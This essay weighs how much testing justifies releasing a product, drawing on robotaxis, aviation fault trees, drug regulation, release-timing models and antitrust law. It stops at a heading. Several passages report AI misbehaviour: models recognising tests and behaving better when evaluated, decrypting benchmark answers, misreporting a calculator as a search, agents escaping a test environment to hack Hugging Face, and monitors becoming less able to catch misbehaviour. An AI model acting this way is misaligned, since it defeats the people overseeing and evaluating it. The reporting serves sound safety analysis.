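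These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. One known bias makes Waymo look worse in the comparison, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes.

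In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Phil Koopman raises a more basic objection to adding up miles. He points out that any software update or change in roads and traffic may invalidate earlier experience. He adds that the human baseline varies a great deal and is hard to determine. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, and nobody knows how many of those miles count as evidence about the current version.

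Nearly all of this evidence came from cars already in service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many autonomous vehicles were on the roads. Regulators let Waymo start on a few streets with much weaker evidence than it has now. Early riders and other road users bore the risk, in return for any lives the cars saved in the meantime.

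### How aviation gets to one in a billion

Regulators in the United States and Europe want any system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the number from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by faults in aircraft systems. For new designs to do no worse, all such faults together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that limit equally among them, which gave each about one in a billion per hour.

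By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a given type of failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once per billion hours. A hundred test aircraft flying nonstop would take about 3,400 years to log those hours. Manufacturers therefore test the parts and calculate the failure rate from the results.

The calculation depends on *redundancy*, meaning that an aircraft has more than one of anything it cannot fly without. Suppose an airliner has three hydraulic systems, any one of which can move the control surfaces, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour. (Real systems fail much less often.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is the product of their individual chances, or one in a billion. A manufacturer can establish the rate of one in a thousand with 3,000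 hours on a test rig without a failure.

Engineers organise such calculations in a *fault tree*. They put the disaster at the top, list the events that could cause it below, and continue down to single components whose failure rates they know from testing and service records. If several failures must all occur to cause an event, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add them, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

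Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a single event with a one in ten million chance per hour can disable all three hydraulic systems. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the target, and a fourth system would not help if the same event disabled it too. On July 19, 1989, a disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for losing all three because nobody had thought it could happen. They steered with the remaining engines to a crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, in which 112 of the 296 people on board died.

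Engineers can also make a mistake at the top of a fault tree, where they decide which events count as catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond and counter the activation within seconds. Under that rating, the rules allowed the software to depend on one sensor.

Software does not fit the method well. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a faulty program fails every time the conditions that trigger the fault arise. Three copies of the program fail together. Writing three different programs for the same job helps less than one might expect. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across one million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were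 independent.

Aviation regulators therefore require a strict development process for software rather than a failure rate. The manufacturer must trace the most critical code to written requirements and test it against them. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, in which Koopman also took part, another contributor observed that RAND had reached the same conclusion as two pairs of researchers, Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini. Both pairs had argued in the early 1990s that testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that safety-critical software needs.

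### Safety cases

When no single test can show that a system is safe enough, a developer can present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use and setting. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, calculations or operating experience. A reviewer can then challenge any step. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, following an inquiry into the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

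A safety case depends on its writers' willingness to find problems. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it.

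Google DeepMind makes a safety case of this kind for its Gemini models in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. It argues that a model cannot successfully *scheme*, meaning knowingly and deceptively pursue an aim its developer did not intend. The company tested whether the model can work out facts about its own situation and get round oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely lacks abilities that scheming requires. The argument does not need the rule of three, because it concerns what a model can do at all, not how often it does it. But it holds only for models that fail the tests and did not fail on purpose.

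### Thirty million clean tests

For failures that a model is certainly capable of, the developer does need a failure rate. To show that a chatbot gives someone seriously dangerous help in fewer than one in ten million interactions, the developer would need 30 million tests without one such failure, by the rule of three. If the model passed and the public then used it a billion times a day, there could still be 100 severe failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 trillion.

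The figure of 100 a day is a 95% upper bound, and the true number may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using this bound as a conservative estimate in later calculations may cause errors. A best guess needs a *prior*, an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before testing began. Two standard priors meant to assume as little as possible give averages of 33 and 17 failures a day from the same 30 million clean tests. Data on earlier models could narrow this range if the new model resembles them.

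A product's makers also need some idea of what failure rate would be acceptable. Carmakers can compare a robotaxi with a human driver, and aviation regulators started from past accidents. Nobody has an equivalent baseline for most of what a chatbot does. The acceptable rate also depends on how serious the failure is, because a hundred rude answers a day would hardly matter, but one answer that helped someone build a biological weapon might.

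### Why testing a model is easier than testing a car

Running thirty million tests is much more practical than driving 275 million miles. Suppose each test is a short exchange that takes ten seconds and costs one cent. A company running 10,000 at a time would finish in under nine hours, for $300,000. It can test exactly the model it will sell and repeat the whole set after every update. That largely answers Koopman's complaint about updates, because no carmaker can drive 275 million miles again for each new version of its software. Dina reports that Huang expects computing for evaluation to grow tenfold, which would let a lab lower the ceiling on the failure rate tenfold.

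The advantage is smaller for agents. If one test is a two-hour task that costs, for illustration, $10, then 30 million tests would cost $300 million and take 10,000 copies of the model 250 days. Long tasks also give a model the most opportunity to do damage.

When tests are easy to run, developers can run enough of them to get a large sample. But if the tests differ from real use in some way that matters, running ten times as many only gives a more precise measure of how the product performs in the tests, not in real use.

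### Test inputs and real use

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials from the same mix of situations that the product will meet in use. OpenAI tried to come close to this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write its own. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Across several GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

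*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that for GPT-5.4, simulating deployment predicted no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories of behavior where the rate changed by at least half. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

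The method also cannot measure the rare failures that matter most. OpenAI does not expect it to work for anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests with deliberately difficult prompts. These tests are better at finding rare failures, but their failure rates do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

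Users will also ask different things of a more capable model, so past conversations are an imperfect sample of future ones. A test counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the grading software catches only half of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had this problem when it looked for models cheating in its evaluations. Its monitor may have missed some cases, so it treats its counts as lower bounds.

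### People who look for failures

Unlike bad weather, which affects cars without any intent, people who want to misuse a model deliberately look for a request that gets past its safeguards. Once they find one, they can reuse and share it, so the failure rate on random requests doesn't measure how well the safeguards work against them.

In December 2025 the British government announced the AI Security Institute's first report on frontier AI trends, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

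Safety against attackers is probably best measured in hours of skilled effort. The American testing company UL similarly rates safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. A bank can use such a rating because it knows roughly how soon a guard will arrive. An AI company would likewise have to notice and respond to an attacker before the attacker succeeded, and a few hours would give it little time.

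### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their diesels to detect tests, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which a model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

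A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is new and somewhat contradictory. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this by adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

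Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for greatly improved its results if the stated purpose was correct, and greatly worsened them if it was wrong. The two findings may be compatible, since the line about agent behaviour also hinted at the test's purpose.

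Even a test that makes a model look worse than it is can mislead a developer, because the next model might look better than it is. Thirty million tests without a failure would reveal little about a model that behaves well because it has inferred what the testers want. Replaying real conversations helps address this, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, each of which misses different problems.

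### No parts with known failure rates

An engineer cannot draw a fault tree for the inside of a frontier model, because none of its billions of learned parameters is a component with a known function or failure rate. Aviation's alternative for software is to trace the code to requirements, but that doesn't work here either, because nobody wrote the parameters to meet a requirement.

Developers can add redundancy around the model. OpenAI, for instance, watches its agents with several layers of automated monitors and human responders (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). If three monitors each missed one bad action in 100, and missed them independently, all three would miss only one in a million. But the monitors are often AI models with much the same training as the model they watch. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a case that one monitor misses is more likely to be missed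 by the others.

Monitors' miss rates are also rising. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of this is happening faster than the institute expected. An aircraft maker can use a pump's service record for years, but a monitor's record with one model may not show how well it will work with the next.

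The aircraft method works best on the ordinary software around a model, such as permissions, spending limits and barriers between networks. Engineers understand how these fail and can put them in a fault tree without knowing how often the model errs. A developer can therefore make a much stronger safety case for a model that drafts letters for a clerk to approve than for the same model working alone with internet access. But the chance that a barrier fails also depends on the model it contains. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment before they hacked Hugging Face, so a barrier that has held weaker models for years may not hold a stronger one.

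## What waiting costs and how to choose a release date

Another week of testing almost always makes a release a little safer, so a company that cared only about avoiding harm from its own product would never release it. Companies have to stop testing at some point because people who would benefit from the product go without it until it is released.

### Two kinds of mistake

A company or regulator can make the mistake of releasing a product that is harmful on balance, or of holding back one that would have been beneficial. Either mistake can kill people. If a new heart drug would save 10,000 people a year, then 10,000 people die because of a year's delay. But the victims of a harmful product are much easier to identify than the victims of a delay. The families of the people who died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes know which agency certified the aircraft, while the family of a patient who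 dies of heart disease a year before the FDA approves the drug that would have saved them may never hear of it.

Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something useful. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the American market. She had earned it, but reviewers don't get medals for approving a good drug six months early. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whom outsiders will later judge knowing how things turned out. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a work of advocacy, goes much further and argues that the agency causes more deaths than it prevents.

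AI companies tend to release too early, because a lab starts earning money from a model on the day it releases it and pays for only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Regulators tend to choose too late a date, so it matters a good deal which of them decides.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of excessive caution by studying the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which made drug makers prove that a new drug works. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

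The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law. To check, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from the years before the law, predicting new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period too, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

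Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that many useless drugs had been sold before 1962. He assumed that doctors find out within about four years whether a drug works, and stop prescribing it if it doesn't. If there had been many useless drugs, the new drugs of that time should have lost market share as doctors learned. They lost very little. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had an average of 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste, while costing patients $330 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs they never got, roughly equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

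Milton Friedman publicised the findings in Newsweek, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman. The profile describes the $300–400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but in the 1973 article the figure is *consumer surplus*, the amount by which a drug's value to its buyers exceeds what they pay for it. Peltzman inferred that value from sales and prices, and left the law's effect on drug safety for a separate book.

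Economists soon debated Peltzman's article, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. The article's weakest step is its assumption about doctors. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works, which is why the law requires controlled trials. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved only for safety, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's main estimate covered only new active ingredients, so it excludes some of those products. Still, it's hard to believe that useless drugs were a trivial problem when nearly a third of the products failed.

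The drop in new drugs is harder to dismiss. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that by 1976 developing a drug cost an estimated 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. *Peltzman Revisited* finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The FDA authorised the first vaccine three weeks after the application, but it relied on a trial with more than 40,000 participants, so the finding supports faster review much more than it supports accepting less evidence.

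AI has also had a small lag. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, particularly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model. Nobody has estimated, as Peltzman did for drugs, what Europeans lost from these delays or what harm the delays prevented.

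### Cars slightly safer than human drivers

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated how many more people would die on the road if self-driving cars were held back until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Some of the cars released early will crash, but they replace human drivers sooner and improve with experience.

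RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The early start saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

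The result depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. It looks more plausible now, at least for Waymo, whose modest fleet in a few cities apparently improved a great deal. Its cars have driven less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles that Americans drive in a year. The comparison also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer, which is very hard to show for deaths.

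Kalra thought the right threshold for putting self-driving cars on sale lay somewhere between beating the average driver and being nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

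### Lives and convenience

The RAND comparison weighs lives against lives. Most products also offer benefits that save no lives, such as convenience or pleasure, and people are uneasy about trading lives for those. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask his first-year students about an evil deity who offers to make life more pleasant in exchange for the deaths of a thousand young people a year, chosen at random. Almost all of them refused, he writes in a 1985 book excerpted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010). He then asked how the gift differs from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

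One of Calabresi's former students replied years later in *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Fifty thousand deaths a year among 300 million people give each person an average annual risk of about one in 6,000. Many people would accept that risk in return for a car, especially since they can lower it by driving carefully. On this view, the students refused because he had asked them to choose for everyone else.

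That reply works better for drivers than for the people they hit. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, notes that 7,080 of the 39,254 Americans killed on the roads in 2024 were on foot. The reply also treats deaths as separate events. If each person has a one in 6,000 chance of dying in a car crash, the country loses a fairly steady number of people each year and carries on. A one in 6,000 chance that an AI model kills everyone gives each person the same risk, but if it happened, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Some of the worst harms people fear from AI are of this kind, and avoiding the product wouldn't protect anyone from them.

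### A simple model of when to release

Suppose a product would do *b* units of good a week and, if its maker released it untested, *h* units of harm. Testing finds faults and the maker fixes them, so after *t* weeks the weekly harm is down to *h*·e^(−λ*t*), where λ measures how quickly testing works. The product becomes obsolete in week *T*, whenever the maker releases it. If the maker releases it after *t* weeks, the total value is

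(*T* − *t*) × (*b* − *h*·e^(−λ*t*))

By waiting another week, the maker gives up a week of net benefit, but it also reduces the harm in every remaining week. It should keep testing while

λ·*h*·e^(−λ*t*)·(*T* − *t*) > *b* − *h*·e^(−λ*t*)

With *b* = 10, *h* = 8 and λ = 0.1, each week of testing removes about a tenth of the remaining harm. If the product will be useful for 26 weeks, the best wait is about 8 weeks, which gives a total value of 115 units, compared with 52 for releasing at once. The exact week matters little, since any wait between 4 and 12 weeks gives at least 88% of the best result. If it will be useful for five years (260 weeks), the best wait is about 30 weeks.

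A short product life is therefore a reason to test less. AI companies could fairly make this argument, since if a company will replace a model within six months, five months of testing would leave at most one month to use it.

The argument is weaker if the release itself could set off a disaster. Suppose there is also a one-off expected loss of 200·e^(−λ*t*) on the day of release, for example from the chance that criminals quickly use the model for a devastating attack. The best wait for the 26-week product rises from 8 weeks to about 13, because the loss is just as large however briefly the product is useful. The 260-week product needs only about one more week, since its maker already planned to test it for so long. If the maker of the 26-week product is unsure of the best date, it should now lean towards waiting longer, because releasing five weeks too early would lose about 19 units, compared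 with about 13 for releasing five weeks too late.

If the value were above about 420 instead of 200, releasing the 26-week product would not be worthwhile on any date. By the time testing had made the product safe enough, too little of its useful life would remain for the benefits to outweigh the risk.

Faster testing can lengthen or shorten the best wait. Without the one-off loss, the best wait for the 26-week product falls to about 6 weeks if λ is 0.3, because the maker finds most of the faults quickly, and also if λ is 0.02, because a further week of testing finds so few.

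The model leaves out a lot. In practice, nobody knows *h* or λ in advance, and testers may never find some faults. The model also assumes that the maker learns nothing from customers, cannot withdraw the product and has no rivals, though a rival's release could shorten the product's useful life. It assumes that the product does no harm during testing and, implicitly, that the people who benefit are the same people who suffer the harm. Economists and philosophers have worked on several of these problems.

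### Learning after the release

A maker that can withdraw a bad product can reasonably release it earlier, because a mistake does less damage and real use reveals faults that testing missed. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) treats approval, withdrawal and liability as parts of one problem. In its model, the firm gathers evidence before release, keeps learning afterwards, and withdraws the product if the new evidence is bad enough.

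They conclude that regulators who require approval should be lenient about granting it. They also advise that the law shield a firm from liability if its product greatly benefits people other than the firm, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage a valuable activity. Liability is useful when those benefits are small, since it discourages the firm from experimenting too much. Vaccines fit the first case well. It is less clear where an AI model belongs, since the same model may help both a hospital and a fraudster.

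All this depends on how easily someone can undo the release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose side effects become clear only once they are under way, when stopping them is costly. Mergers are an example, because two firms are hard to separate after they have combined their staff and factories. The release of an open-weight model is even harder to undo. A regulator could reasonably be lenient with a model that runs only on its maker's servers and much stricter with the same model if the maker plans to publish its weights.

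### Racing a rival, or waiting for one

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a competitor to the release decision, so that two firms each have an AI model that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model now and learn from what happens whether it is safe, or test it privately for one period and release it in the next if the tests find nothing wrong. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters.

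Illustrative numbers in their formulas show how a race starts. Suppose the two models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20% chance of the latter. A sole seller earns 1 unit of profit per period if its model is safe and has to pay 5 units if it is unsafe. Testing catches every unsafe model, and a lab that releases first keeps 80% of the market. The expected profits are as follows, with lab A's first.

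| | Lab B tests first | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests first** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.44 |
| **Lab A releases now** | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A and B each earn more by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release untested models and earn 0.30 each, although they would have earned 0.40 each if both had tested. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this prisoner's dilemma, which arises in this example even though the tests are perfect.

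If the first lab to release keeps only 70% of the market, releasing alone earns it 0.36, less than the 0.40 from testing together. Neither lab now wants to release first, but each still wants to release if it expects the other to. Choi and his colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The labs could avoid it without an enforceable contract if each had good reason to believe that the other would wait.

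Firms are more likely to race when being first is worth more and when their models are more alike. If the models share the same faults, then when one turns out safe, the other probably will too, so each firm expects to face a competitor in the next period. That makes an early lead more valuable.

The same similarity can also produce too much waiting. When testing is unreliable, each firm may hold back and let the other find out whether the technology is safe, since it can learn from a rival's disaster without having one itself. Both could then delay a model even when releasing it would have benefited them jointly. In practice, racing looks like the more pressing problem for frontier labs.

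Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability would give a firm with no rivals the right incentive. If the harm to society is *D*, and customers gain *C* units for every unit of profit, the firm should pay *D*/(1 + *C*). When customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, for example, it should pay a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would lead it to wait too long, because it receives only part of the benefit. With two firms, the right level of liability isn't enough, because each still gains by releasing before the other. The paper therefore suggests reducing the advantage of being first or, where that isn't possible, regulating releases directly.

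The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI system after one period and that no further harm follows. This is optimistic for the disasters that worry people most, and relaxing the assumption would strengthen the case for testing first.

A mandatory waiting period meant to stop a release race could backfire. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preliminary paper posted in March, models firms that improve their systems over time but want to be first, so they release too early for society's good. If the government makes them wait between announcing a model and releasing it, they race to announce instead. Because the model's quality is fixed at the announcement, the public gets a worse model after a longer wait. In Qi's analysis, a minimum quality standard works better and can produce the ideal release date.

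Whether this happens in practice depends on whether developers can improve a model during the wait. The 30 days the government gets with a model under the June executive order could be useful if government testers report faults and the developer fixes them. If the developer submits a finished model and starts on the next one, Qi's worry applies. A quality standard would avoid the problem, but someone would first have to find a reliable way to measure whether a model meets it.

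### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, which is a much larger decision than releasing one model. He thinks launching it is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI development have made. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without the operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom believes superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and ageing.

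He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. He then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. In most cases the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when research makes fairly slow progress, and shorter when progress is either very fast or negligible, the same pattern as in the weekly model above. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, while warning that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

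The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom says he counts only people alive now, and notes that very long delays can be best if future generations are counted too. Anyone who also cares whether humanity survives will accept far less risk than he does.

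The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody, including healthy 20-year-olds, who would have good reason to wait longer than people who are dying. The comparison is little help with an ordinary release in 2026 either, because a slightly better chatbot will not cure ageing, so releasing it a month sooner would not save five million lives.

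### When delay helps attackers or hides a danger

Waiting to release a model has greater downsides because the model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The model can also do good that its maker doesn't count, such as helping people defend themselves against other AI systems, and waiting delays that good.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that holding back a finished model may make things worse if the company keeps using it internally. Its main concern is AI systems that do AI research. If such a system has the wrong goals, it could pass them on to its successors inside the company, and it may be too late to stop those successors by the time anyone considers releasing them. Delaying the public release doesn't prevent this, and during the delay outside researchers can't study the model, defenders can't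 use it, and the public has an outdated idea of what AI can do.

The author's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company began using internally on February 24 and had not released to the public four months later. Partners had limited access, but the author thinks this misses most of the benefits of a full release. The author recommends delaying releases only if the company also slows development and internal use, and suggests in a footnote that companies should publicly release each model that is nearly able to automate AI research before using it for that research.

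The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them. Repairs still take time, so defenders benefit from a head start. Early access for trusted partners under the June executive order is meant to provide one, though small hospitals are unlikely to be included. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A model can help someone design a pathogen far faster than a country can stockpile vaccines, and the author agrees that defenders are probably in a weaker position there than in cybersecurity.

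The post also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release helps rival labs speed up their research, which may be the release's biggest drawback. The author is "far from confident" in the conclusion. But the post is right on its central point that a delay that applies only to customers leaves the risks inside the company unchanged. In the weekly model, if each week of waiting did 3 units of harm, the best wait for the 26-week product would fall from 8 weeks to 6. Restricting what the company does with the AI model in the meantime would reduce that harm and make a longer wait worthwhile again.

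### Agreeing to wait

In the example of the two labs, both earn more if they agree to test first, just as firms in a cartel earn more by coordinating. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm is large, society usually gains too if both firms wait, but a court cannot easily tell a safety agreement from one that only protects profits.

A court in California may soon have to estimate the cost of waiting. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value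 of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They cite *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence that the coordination began in July.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and four executives publicly supporting an idea is fairly weak evidence of that. A detailed pact with dates and limits would be much easier to challenge.

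An agreement among AI labs to slow down might violate antitrust law even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule barring its members from competing on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court held that they could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The labs would be making much the same argument, though they could add that they were restraining a specific danger and not competition in general.

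AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

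The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. That should be enough for sharing test methods or warning each other about a dangerous fault, but it is less likely to be enough for an agreement on when to release models. Congress could solve that problem by setting the limits itself, because companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with competitors.

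Carmakers have shown how cooperation on safety can go wrong. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on air pollution. Since the 1950s the companies had shared research and patents on pollution controls, which they presented as a public service. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the controls and to install them only on agreed dates. It said that in 1961 they agreed not to fit one device nationwide until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements.

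Those carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy, while the AI companies are accused of delaying a product that may be dangerous. But an agreement between AI companies could easily delay both products and remedies. If labs promise not to release a model until it passes a certain test, any of them can still test more thoroughly or adopt a better safeguard before the others do. If they promise to introduce safeguards only at the same time, they all have to wait for the slowest lab, as the government believed had happened with the carmakers.

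## Holding finished products before delivery

A carmaker can stop its own trucks from leaving the factory without an agreement with its competitors. Carmakers do this fairly often, and Huang's advice to AI companies most resembles this practice.

### How a delivery hold works

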